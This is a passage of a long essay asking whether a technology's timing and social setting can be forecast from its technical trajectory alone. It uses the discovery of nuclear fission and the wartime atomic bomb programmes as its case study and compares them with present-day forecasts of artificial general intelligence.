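# Can the timing and social setting of a transformative technology be foreseen from its technical trajectory alone?

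## What would it mean to foresee a technology's arrival from its technical trajectory?

Technology forecasters try to predict which new technologies will become possible, when they will arrive, and how they will affect the societies that get them. Many extrapolate from trends in scientific findings and in the performance and cost of devices. One objection is that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it appears and who has it, none of which can be read from these trends. The main test case is the atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War broke out, and the United States dropped bombs built on that discovery in August 1945.

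An essay in the online magazine UnHerd puts the reader in the position of an informed layperson in the early 1930s trying to predict what atomic energy will do to the world. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy had argued as early as 1909 that the atom held enough energy to power cities or blow them up, and H. G. Wells had drawn on Soddy's work for a novel in which aeroplanes drop atomic bombs. But Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from this source was "talking moonshine". The essay concludes that a layperson faced with this disagreement should have been uncertain and a little frightened. A layperson who sided with Soddy would have been right, but still would not have known whether the bomb would come in 1940 or 1990, which country would have it first, or whether that country would be at war.

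### The physics in brief

In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, such as that of uranium, and the nucleus splits into two large pieces, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a useful release of energy requires scaling up a single fission by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A chain reaction can do this because the number of fissions can multiply at every step. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which a chain reaction sustains itself, and the simplest bomb fires one piece below that mass into another so that together they exceed it.

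Ordinary uranium won't work in an atomic bomb because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common uranium-238, so engineers have to sort the atoms by weight. This process, called isotope separation, takes a huge industrial plant. The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium can be extracted chemically, which is much easier, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design.

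### Four things a forecast can be about

A forecast can address four things: whether such a weapon is possible, when it will arrive, in what setting, and with what consequences. Arrival means the first working version that people can use for the technology's main purpose, as distinct from the discovery it rests on. The first test of the bomb, on 16 July 1945, came about six and a half years after the discovery. The setting is the political, economic and military circumstances at the time and place of arrival, including who holds the technology. A forecaster can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Soddy was right that the weapon was possible but gave no date. Wells correctly predicted one detail of the bomb's use, that it would be dropped from an aeroplane, decades early and without any knowledge of the war in which this would happen.

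People who disagree about forecasts are often forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, makes this point about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The study separates technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to confusion between the three. Its best example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Wording may explain some of that 69-year gap but would not explain most of it, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing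 alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

A technical trajectory is the path of a technology's scientific findings, performance and cost, described without reference to who pays for or uses the technology. The economist Dosi (1982) gave the idea its standard form in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) later restated it, starting from the "paradigm", the body of knowledge and problem-solving habits that engineers in a field share, together with a basic model of the thing they build. The trajectory is how the opportunities in that paradigm are gradually developed. For aircraft, it can be traced through changes in wing load, take-off weight, speed and range.

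Cimoli and Dosi also give the best reason to think a forecast from the technology alone might work. They hold that the knowledge base shapes the rate and direction of technical change whatever the market rewards, so the same regularities should appear under quite different prices. If that is right, a forecaster can extend an established line without knowing much about the economy around it. But the theory has two limits. Lasting shocks to prices or demand can permanently alter which of several rival paradigms spreads, and a radical change in knowledge breaks the pattern altogether. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a digest of the 1982 article, reports that Dosi gave economic and institutional forces a direct part in the initial choice of paradigm and had no model to predict that choice. Both limits apply to fission. It opened a new line, and in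 1933 there was no curve of bomb performance to extend.

### The argument and who makes it

The case against forecasts from the technology alone has three premises:

1. A technology's consequences depend on the setting in which it arrives.
2. The setting depends on the date and place of arrival.
3. The date and place depend on money, war, chance and particular individuals, and the technical trajectory contains none of these.

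If all three hold, a forecaster who knows only the trajectory lacks something that the consequences depend on.

The second premise is close to true by definition. It matters because settings can change quickly. The physicist Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, thinks the war would almost certainly have taken a different form if fission had been discovered even two years earlier, and two years is a small error for a technology forecast.

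Historians of technology have long held the first premise. Melvin Kranzberg wrote in 1986 that the same technology can have quite different results in different contexts, when explaining his much-quoted "law" that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral. Schatzberg, in *Kranzberg's First Law*, doubts that this adds much to the familiar observation that actions have unintended consequences. That is a fair criticism of the bare statement, but specific cases make it more informative. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) contrasts the contraceptive pill, which transformed societies partly because norms about sex and women's work changed along with it, with tracking technology, which let companies amass personal data because people did not change their habits enough to protect their privacy. Nobody could have predicted how users would respond just from knowing how well the trackers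 worked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the general point by comparing invention to opening a door, since walking through it is a separate choice.

For the third premise, Ord's account of the bomb is the most useful, because it sets out the logical structure of the prerequisites. A country needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a working design for either a uranium-235 or a plutonium bomb, and a major political commitment. The first two requirements lie on the technical trajectory, but the political commitment lies outside it, and no amount of technical success could replace it. Ord also calls the whole process "stochastic", with no guarantee that a second run would go the same way.

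The technical trajectory also provides some evidence about the social setting. A weapon that requires an enormous industrial programme will probably come from a large state, and quite possibly from one already at war, since few things increase government spending as much as war. The high cost of isotope separation was therefore some evidence about where and in what circumstances the atomic bomb would be built. The trajectory narrows the range of likely settings but doesn't determine which one will occur.

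Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) state the whole argument most explicitly in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*. They too imagine an observer in the 1930s who already understands that physics permits an atomic bomb. They think this observer probably could not have foreseen its use at the end of a world war, and then the Cold War, but that someone who compared possible timelines for the technology with possible futures for the societies around it might have had a chance. They then suppose that the bomb had arrived in the early 1930s and ask who would have had it and whether they would have used it. They leave those questions open but are fairly confident that the following decades would have looked drastically different.

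As a remedy for AI, they propose writing several scenarios of the technology and several of its context, then placing each technology scenario in each context. Their modest trial of this method considers software that groups research papers across disciplines. They expect the software to have little effect in a university whose departments rarely work together, and to speed up collaboration in one that has already started to remove the barriers between departments.

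The thought experiment is weak evidence. The claim that history would have been drastically different rests on intuition, because Virmajoki and Laakkonen decline to say in which direction. They also describe the development of atomic weapons as "inevitable" once the scientific breakthroughs had come, which is in tension with the third premise. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that they think the bomb was more or less certain after the discovery of fission, but its date and owner were not, which would still be enough for the argument.

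Other writers hold parts of the same view without drawing the conclusion about forecasting. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and holds that nobody can fully understand the development of nuclear technology outside the Cold War. This is a claim about explanation, and a historian may need the Cold War to explain what happened even if a forecaster could have guessed the outline without it.

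### How much does the setting matter?

Schatzberg's complaint points to what is missing so far, which is a quantity. Consequences might vary enormously from one setting to another, or hardly at all, and "depend on" covers both. A standard identity of probability theory makes the difference visible:

P(C | T) = Σ P(C | T, S) × P(S | T), summed over all settings S

Here P means probability and the upright bar means "given". C is a consequence, such as a state using a new weapon on a city. T is the technical trajectory, as far as the forecaster knows it. S is a setting, and the settings must cover every possibility without overlap. Σ means adding up the results for all the settings. The left side is the forecast from the technology alone. On the right, P(C | T, S) is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of C if the technology arrives in setting S, and P(S | T) is the probability of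 that setting given the trajectory.

Anyone who gives a single probability for C has therefore averaged over possible settings, using weights they may never have written down. They can easily give all the weight to the world as it is on the day of the forecast.

Suppose that a state will use a new weapon on a city with probability 0.9 if the weapon arrives during a total war and 0.2 if it arrives in peace, and that the probability of war at arrival is 0.3. The overall probability of use is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. This average is correct, but it is not the probability of use in either war or peace. It also depends on the political forecast, even when the physics is unchanged. If the chance of war were put at 0.1, the result would be 0.27, and if it were put at 0.6, the result would be 0.62.

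Variance measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an event that either happens or does not, it equals the probability of the event times the probability of its absence, here 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.242. Not knowing the setting contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.103, which is about 43 per cent of the total. The rest would remain even if the forecaster knew for certain whether there would be a war. If the conditional probabilities were instead 0.6 in war and 0.5 in peace, the setting's share would drop below 1 per cent, and a forecaster who ignored it would forecast almost as well as one who knew it.

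This is also the practical case for conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines and capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because a single probability does not show a government what its own choices would change. In the invented example, the conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are more useful to a planner than the overall probability of 0.41.

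The argument has three versions, which differ in strength. According to the strong version, no social consequence can be forecast from the technical trajectory. A single counterexample would refute this, and isotope separation comes close to being one, because the first uranium-235 bomb was not going to be built in a private workshop, whatever the politics of the time. According to the weak version, the social setting adds some uncertainty to the forecast. Almost everyone would accept this, even technological determinists, who believe that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines the social changes that follow.

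The moderate version holds that some consequences can be foreseen from the trajectory and others cannot, so the setting accounts for almost none of the uncertainty about some consequences and a very large share of it about others. Virmajoki and Laakkonen need only this version, and it is the one worth testing. It is suspiciously easy to hold after the event, when anyone can sort the consequences into the foreseeable and the rest. A proper test would compare the bomb's effects across settings, but the bomb arrived only once. The missing values of P(C | T, S) therefore have to come from counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had some past event gone differently, which historians can argue for but cannot observe.

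## Could anyone in the early 1930s have foreseen when fission would be found?

The discovery of fission is a hard test of the third premise, that a technology's date depends on money, war, chance and particular people, because it should have been the easiest step towards the bomb to date from the science alone. A few small academic groups did the work with cheap equipment, no government had asked for it, and none of the groups was trying to make a weapon.

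### What physicists could calculate

Soddy's confidence came from radioactivity. Radium gives off heat year after year without visibly using itself up, so each atom must hold far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) follow four decades of public argument on the subject and quote Soddy's 1903 description of the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives." Around 1915 he estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. He also saw why it was difficult to release. In a chemical explosive each molecule that breaks up sets off others, but a radium atom breaks up without affecting its neighbours, and nobody could speed up the process.

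Rutherford was sceptical because splitting nuclei took far more energy than it released. In 1932 two of his colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, fired protons at lithium and split some of the nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electronvolts. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With protons of 1 MeV, the experimenters put in 100 million MeV for every 17 they got out, or about six million times as much energy. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933 was reasonable as a comment on this process, and he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal". He was more guarded in private, telling Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, around 1930 that experiments on nuclei might some day matter to the country's defence.

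Few people on either side offered a date, and the dates they did offer were of little use. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that humanity would inevitably get atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had travelled to the moon, and the first moon landing came 24 years after Hiroshima. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". By then Enrico Fermi's laboratory in Rome had already split uranium without realising it. Bohr's expertise did not help him here, which fits the wider pattern reported in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976). That paper compared American predictions with what happened and found that accuracy was at best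 weakly related to technical expertise.

Physicists in the early 1930s could have estimated how much energy fission would release, because they had measured enough atomic masses to compare elements. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons would separately. By Einstein's E = mc², the missing mass corresponds to the energy that binds the nucleus together. This binding energy is about 7.6 MeV per particle in uranium and about 8.5 MeV per particle in elements of half its weight. Splitting a uranium nucleus of 236 particles (uranium-235 plus the neutron that strikes it) should therefore release about 236 × 0.9, or a little over 200 MeV.

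Splitting a uranium nucleus releases twelve times as much energy as the lithium reaction. Pearson notes that Werner Heisenberg had established the relevant pattern of binding energies qualitatively in 1933, before anyone had fired a neutron at uranium, and that a formula from 1935 and 1936 gave good numerical values for it. Yet nobody seems to have concluded that splitting uranium would release so much energy until after fission was discovered.

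From there to the power of a bomb takes three lines of arithmetic, using 4.18 × 10¹² joules for the energy of a thousand tons of TNT (a kiloton):

1 kg of uranium-235 contains (1000 ÷ 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei

2.56 × 10²⁴ × 200 MeV × 1.60 × 10⁻¹³ joules per MeV ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ joules

8.2 × 10¹³ ÷ 4.18 × 10¹² ≈ 20 kilotons

Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of fissile material releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Soddy's estimate implies about a sixtieth of that for the same weight. A competent physicist in 1934 could have corrected it quickly.

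None of this shows how to release the energy, or how long it will take to find a way. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, compares E = mc² with Newton's laws, which apply to ballistic missiles but don't show whether such missiles are possible. The same tables of masses had shown since about 1920 that fusing hydrogen into helium would release even more energy per gram. Francis Aston, who measured many of those masses, calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but a century after Aston's calculation, engineers were still trying to build a fusion power station.

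### Szilard's search and the American report of 1937

One person, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, did think seriously about a mechanism. He had left Berlin for London after the Nazis came to power, and in September 1933 he was annoyed by a newspaper account of the "moonshine" speech. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he was waiting at traffic lights near Russell Square when he thought of a nucleus that absorbs one neutron, splits into smaller parts and gives off two neutrons, which split two more nuclei. The splitting is probably a detail added in hindsight. Badash and colleagues write that Szilard wanted an element that would yield two neutrons for every one it absorbed, by whatever process, and had no idea that heavy nuclei could break in half.

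The idea answered Soddy's difficulty, because neutrons would carry the reaction from one atom to the next. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus that would repel a proton. Szilard began filing patents in the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had much the same idea that year. When someone asked him whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that if anybody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". This was an excellent conditional forecast because it specified what to look for, but Landau did not say whether such a reaction existed or when somebody would find it.

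Szilard was better prepared than anyone to foresee the discovery of fission, but he gave up on it at about the time it happened. He had pinned his hopes on the wrong elements, beryllium, iodine and indium. He had no money for a systematic search through the elements and could not interest British physicists in one. In the last days of 1938, with indium ruled out, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent. Hahn and Strassmann had sent off their paper on 22 December. A month later, when the news had reached New York, Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

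The United States government had meanwhile tried to forecast technology on a large scale. In 1937 a federal committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. It ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The thirteen inventions it picked out for immediate study included the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, television, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses and the automobile trailer, but not atomic energy.

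Every item on the list already existed in some form, and the committee was asking what would happen as these things spread. The list was rather good for that purpose. No such list can include an effect that no one has yet identified. But the omission does show the limits of working forward from existing inventions. In 1937 the raw material for the most consequential technology of the next decade consisted of some confusing measurements in radiochemistry journals, which the physicists who made them had misread.

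### The near misses

Those measurements began in Rome after Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced in Paris, in January 1934, that they had made ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them with alpha particles (two protons and two neutrons). Most physicists who followed them also used alpha particles, but Fermi switched to neutrons. Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist then in London, thought this silly because neutrons were so much scarcer. He later conceded in *The Discovery of Fission* (Frisch and Wheeler, 1967) that he had overlooked how much more effective each neutron is.

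Fermi's group worked through the elements in order. In most heavy ones, the nucleus absorbed the neutron and then emitted an electron, which turned it into the next element up. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so the same process would produce an unknown element, number 93. The group expected one, or perhaps two, new radioactive substances but found at least four, with half-lives (the time in which half the atoms decay) of 10 seconds, 40 seconds, 13 minutes and 90 minutes.

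Fermi's group used a standard chemical method to identify what they had made. A chemist adds a small amount of a known element to the solution and makes it precipitate. If the radioactivity comes down with it, the radioactive substance is chemically similar to that element. The group ruled out the elements just below uranium, as far down as lead. They stopped there because physicists believed that a neutron could not knock anything bigger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus, so element 93 seemed to be the remaining possibility.

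A mistake in the periodic table then made the wrong identification seem correct. Holden (1989), in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, explains that chemists of the time expected element 93 to resemble rhenium. The 13-minute substance was really technetium, element 43, a fragment of split uranium. Technetium sits directly above rhenium in the table and has similar chemistry, so the substance behaved as chemists expected element 93 to.

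Within months, Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped to discover rhenium, pointed out that Fermi had not excluded all the lighter elements. She raised the possibility of fission four years before its discovery, writing that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments". Fermi's group discussed her paper but did not act on it.

Historians and participants have given several reasons why no one pursued Noddack's idea. Physicists rarely read the journal that published it. She had also claimed, with her husband, to have found element 43 in natural ores, and Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, suggested long afterwards that this claim had damaged her credibility. Holden thinks that can't be right, since Segrè did not establish the element until 1937. The explanation that best fits the behaviour of everyone involved is that her idea seemed physically impossible.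 In a letter to Inference, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein quotes Hahn's printed Nobel lecture, which gives this reason. Bernstein adds that Noddack proposed no mechanism and did not check whether energy would allow it. She never tried the experiment herself. A forecaster who had read everything published in 1934 would have come across the right answer but would have had no good reason to prefer it to the others.

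Fermi's group could still have found fission by accident. They put uranium in an ionisation chamber, a device that gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through gas, to see whether neutrons made uranium emit energetic alpha particles. Uranium emits weaker alpha particles all the time, so they wrapped the sample in thin aluminium foil to block these. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus carry far more energy than any alpha particle, but their large electric charge makes them lose that energy very quickly, so the foil stopped them too. Without the foil, the fragments would have produced enormous pulses.

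At Cambridge, James Chadwick and Maurice Goldhaber used a foil for the same purpose and missed the fragments in the same way. In Berlin in 1938, the physicist Gottfried von Droste saw the pulses. His oscilloscope trace occasionally shot off the screen, but he blamed electrostatic trouble and stopped it with aluminium foil. Frisch and Wheeler point out that he would have found fission if he had instead set his amplifier to ignore small pulses. According to Pearson, other groups also saw such pulses and blamed their electronics.

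Von Droste was in Berlin indirectly because of a mistake by Aristid von Grosse, a chemist in the United States, who had suggested that one of Fermi's substances was protactinium, element 91. Lise Meitner and Otto Hahn had discovered protactinium, and the claim prompted Meitner, a physicist, to persuade Hahn to work with her again after more than a decade apart. They soon showed that von Grosse was wrong, but by then the uranium results had become so strange that they carried on, and Strassmann joined them. By 1937 they had at least nine radioactive decays to explain. They thought they had made whole families of elements beyond uranium, in parallel chains of a kind no other heavy element showed.

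According to Pearson, Strassmann reported signs of barium, element 56, in the irradiated uranium in 1936, and Meitner told him to leave that to the physicists and throw his results away. Pearson's source is a biography of Strassmann that appeared 45 years later, so the wording may have been embellished. If the story is broadly true, the Berlin group had the decisive evidence more than two years before they accepted it.

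The Paris group came even closer. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić, a Yugoslav chemist, covered their samples with metal foil so that only the most penetrating radiation got through, hoping to isolate a single substance. They found one with a half-life of 3.5 hours. They first took it for thorium, but Hahn wrote to tell them it wasn't. In the summer of 1938 they reported that it behaved most like lanthanum, element 57, though they believed they could partly separate the two. If the activity had stayed completely with lanthanum, they would have had to ask whether it was lanthanum. Holden suggests that the sample was a mixture of lanthanum-141 and yttrium-92, whose half-lives are 3.9 and 3.54 hours. If so, the Paris group missed fission because two unrelated fragments happen to decay at nearly the same rate.

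Hahn was irritated and set out to correct them. Meitner had fled Germany in July, after the annexation of Austria removed the protection her Austrian nationality had given her, so Hahn and Strassmann repeated the Paris work without her. They found new activities that precipitated with barium. Radium sits below barium in the periodic table and behaves much like it, so they assumed they had made radium, element 88. This was already hard to explain, because the uranium nucleus would have had to emit two alpha particles at once.

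Then they tried to separate their "radium" from the barium. When barium bromide crystallises in stages, any radium present collects in the first crystals. Hahn had used this technique for thirty years. As a check, they mixed in a known radioactive form of radium. The known radium collected in the first crystals, but the new substance stayed evenly spread through the barium, which showed that it was barium too. In their paper, they stated the chemistry firmly but allowed that a series of strange coincidences might have misled them. Twelve days before they submitted it, Fermi had received the Nobel Prize, partly for his mistaken claim to have discovered elements beyond uranium.

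### Why theory ruled fission out

The belief that stopped Fermi at lead was a respectable one. In 1928 George Gamow had explained how alpha particles escape from nuclei. Nuclear forces hold the particle in, and outside their short range electrical repulsion pushes it away. Between the two lies a barrier, which in classical physics the particle has too little energy to climb. Quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of getting through anyway. That chance falls exponentially as the following quantity grows:

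Z₁ × Z₂ ÷ √Q

Z₁ and Z₂ are the electric charges of the two pieces, and Q is the energy released. When uranium emits an alpha particle, the product of the charges is 2 × 90 = 180. When it splits into equal halves, the product is 46 × 46 = 2,116. Fission releases much more energy, which makes it more likely, but not nearly enough to offset the larger product of charges. According to Pearson, when a slow neutron strikes uranium, fission into two equal pieces should be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the emission of an alpha particle, which is far too unlikely for anyone to design an experiment to look for it.

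The arithmetic was correct, but it was based on a picture in which the neutron strikes one ready-made cluster inside the nucleus and knocks it out while everything else stays put. Bohr undermined this picture in 1936. Experiments had shown that heavy nuclei absorb slow neutrons strongly at certain energies, in very narrow peaks. Peaks this narrow imply that the nucleus holds together for about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds after the neutron enters, around a hundred thousand times longer than a neutron needs to fly across it. Bohr concluded that the neutron shares its energy with the other particles through many collisions, and that the nucleus breaks up only later.

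This was a necessary step towards fission, but a large piece breaking loose from Bohr's nucleus would still have had to get through the same barrier. Bohr and his colleague Fritz Kalckar considered how the whole nucleus might vibrate, but they treated it as an elastic solid. If they had treated it as a drop of liquid changing shape, they might well have predicted fission. Gamow had already proposed a liquid-drop model of the nucleus in 1930, and Bohr's first research had been on jets of water.

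Meitner and her nephew Frisch found the explanation on a walk in the Swedish snow at Christmas 1938, after Hahn had written to her about the barium. They pictured the nucleus as a liquid drop. Surface tension keeps a drop round, but in a nucleus the electrical repulsion between protons works against that tension, and the repulsion grows with the number of protons. Frisch worked out that the two cancel at about element 100. Uranium, at 92, is therefore a very wobbly drop, and the energy from a captured neutron can stretch it until it forms a waist and divides.

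Two separate estimates of the energy released then agreed. If barium (charge 56) and krypton (charge 36) are about 14 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart when they separate, their repulsion gives them 1.44 × 56 × 36 ÷ 14 ≈ 207 MeV. Meitner, working on the spot from remembered nuclear masses, found that the lost mass would also supply about 200 MeV. The nucleus could divide without tunnelling, so Gamow's calculation did not apply.

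On 13 January 1939 Frisch put uranium in an ionisation chamber without a foil and saw the pulses. It was "a very easy experiment", as he recalled in Frisch and Wheeler, and he did it only because a colleague prompted him. The barrier argument still had some influence. Later that month at Berkeley, the physicist Luis Alvarez brought the news to Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer gave a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the pulses, and within minutes Oppenheimer was suggesting that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about bombs.

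### How wide was the window?

Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, another of Fermi's collaborators, both thought afterwards that they could have found fission in 1935. But they already knew the answer by then, which usually makes a discovery seem easier than it was. Frisch thought that even in late 1936, when Bohr's picture was available, it would have taken a stroke of genius to think of fission.

These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because Frisch was talking about predicting fission and the Italians were talking about finding it by accident, which required no theory. The chambers and amplifiers existed in 1932, the neutron source and the uranium were together on a bench in Rome in 1934, and Pearson argues that Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939. So 1934 or 1935 seems a fair estimate of when fission could first have been found.

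The best evidence for the late end of the range comes from Berkeley, where Alvarez's student Philip Abelson had been studying uranium under neutron bombardment when Alvarez read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* and told him. Wellerstein quotes a statement that Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote soon after the war: if the Germans had kept their discovery to themselves, "we would have found it within a few weeks". Abelson's work in his laboratory gave Lawrence grounds for this claim, but Lawrence was also arguing against secrecy in basic science at the time, and the claim helped his case. "Within a few weeks" may be optimistic. But the Paris group was also very close, and Savić believed that a reminder of Noddack's paper would have been enough to solve his lanthanum problem. It is hard to imagine all these groups missing fission much beyond the end of 1939.

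Fission could therefore have been discovered at any point in a window of four or five years, and it was actually discovered near the end. Historians can identify this period only because they know what was discovered. A forecaster in 1933 knew the atomic masses and knew about the neutron, but had no reason to think that uranium would split, and so could not have said that the discovery would soon be possible.

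Lawrence's remark belongs to an old line of thought about science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn, who later directed the federal report, and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once the necessary knowledge has accumulated, somebody will take the next step. In 1961 Robert Merton went further, arguing that independent multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries credited to one person are multiples that publication cut short, because rivals stop work when they hear the news. Fission fits Merton's description well, because Abelson was the rival who stopped.

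Near-simultaneous discovery is good evidence that fission would have been found only weeks or months later if Hahn and Strassmann had never worked on uranium, but it is no evidence that fission could not have been found sooner. A list of such discoveries contains only cases in which people succeeded at about the same time, so it cannot show how long they had all been missing the same thing.

A simple model separates inevitability from timing. Suppose that in each year there is a constant rate λ at which the laboratories working on uranium, taken together, find fission. Then:

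P(found within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.25 per year, an invented figure, the average wait is four years. The probability of discovery is then 92 per cent within ten years and over 99 per cent within twenty, so discovery is nearly inevitable. But its date is hard to predict, because the middle 80 per cent of possible waits runs from five months to just over nine years. No single laboratory matters very much. If four equally good laboratories share the work and one closes, the average wait grows only from four years to five years and four months.

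The model is too optimistic in treating the laboratories as independent. Rome, Paris, Berlin and Cambridge all accepted the same rule about what a neutron could knock out of a nucleus, and three of them put a foil in the same place, so together they were not much more likely to find fission than one laboratory alone. The rate of discovery was probably very low from 1934 until the Paris result of 1938, and then rose sharply as the chemistry became impossible to explain away. By that autumn a well-informed insider might have guessed that the accepted view would have to change within a year. Nobody is known to have predicted a new source of energy in that time, and Szilard was becoming more doubtful of one.

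How far this history supports the third premise is debatable, but it supports the part about chance and particular people much better than the part about money and war. Politics did affect the work by driving Meitner out of her laboratory and leaving Szilard a refugee without one. But most of the delay came from within science, from a mistaken rule, a strip of foil and an unlucky pair of half-lives. A technological determinist could fairly reply that the social setting had little to do with the delay, which shows only that the technical trajectory is hard to predict.

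Four years is a short delay to a historian of physics; botanists overlooked Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for 34 years. But in the 1930s, a four-year error in predicting the discovery of fission could span the change from an uneasy peace to the eve of a world war. In early 1935, Germany had only just begun to rearm openly. By December 1938, it had annexed Austria and part of Czechoslovakia. AIP's *Nuclear energy chronology* places the Munich crisis between the Paris result in August and the barium result in December. German troops took the rest of the Czech lands on 15 March 1939, the day physicists at Columbia University completed experiments showing that fission releases neutrons.

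The place of discovery wasn't fixed either. An earlier discovery would most likely have come from Rome, under Mussolini, and a slightly later one from Paris or California. The place probably mattered less than the date, because in peacetime physicists published what they found. Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared in Berlin on 6 January 1939, and by the end of the month physicists in Copenhagen, New York, Paris, Washington, Baltimore and Berkeley had observed uranium splitting.

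## Why did the first atomic bomb come from the United States in 1945?

Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility within about a week of one another. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's group published a measurement suggesting that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. By 1941 the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had nuclear programmes. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment. All five started from the same published physics, but only the United States had a bomb when the war ended. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

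Comparing the five programmes helps to separate what physicists knew from what governments did about it, but the comparison is imperfect because the programmes were not independent. Britain gave its results to the United States, Soviet spies copied from both, and the war helped some programmes and deprived others of resources.

### What each country had to get right

For each type of bomb, Ord lays out a tree of further prerequisites. For the uranium-235 bomb, a country needed ore, a method of isotope separation and the idea of using the fast neutrons that fission releases, without slowing them down. Slow neutrons cause fission more readily, so physicists tended to think of them first. But a slow-neutron bomb would heat up and push itself apart before much of the uranium had split.

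To build a plutonium bomb, a country needed a reactor, a machine that runs a controlled chain reaction. A reactor running on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons down. The country then had to extract the plutonium and squeeze it with a precisely shaped explosion, a technique called implosion.

Ord's account of the four larger programmes gives this picture:

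| | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-neutron uranium bomb | 1941, with British help | early 1940 | apparently never considered | worked it out |
| Idea of a plutonium bomb | May 1940 | early 1941 | July 1940 | 1943, through spies |
| Graphite as a moderator | measured correctly | measured wrongly | rejected | measured correctly by 1940 |
| Government support | minor from 1939, huge from 1942 | moderate from 1940 | moderate from 1939 | moderate only from 1943 |

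No country led in every area of research. The Soviets published their graphite result in an American journal, and the British and Germans seem to have missed it. But Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor had to be a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which they calculated would not run on ordinary uranium. Szilard had thought of a better layout in July 1939, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using ordinary uranium, the Soviets found the same layout almost immediately. Such mistakes were easy to correct once someone had a reason to look again.

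A forecaster who ranked the five powers by their grasp of bomb physics in mid-1941 would probably have put Britain first. The United States pulled ahead through political commitment and industrial capacity, which the others lacked to varying degrees. Japan had about 100 researchers and was short of uranium. The war that led to the American bomb delayed the Soviet programme, which dropped far down the list of priorities when Germany invaded in 1941 and restarted with about 20 scientists. In 1943 the Soviets had a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needed about 50.

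### How the United States came to commit itself

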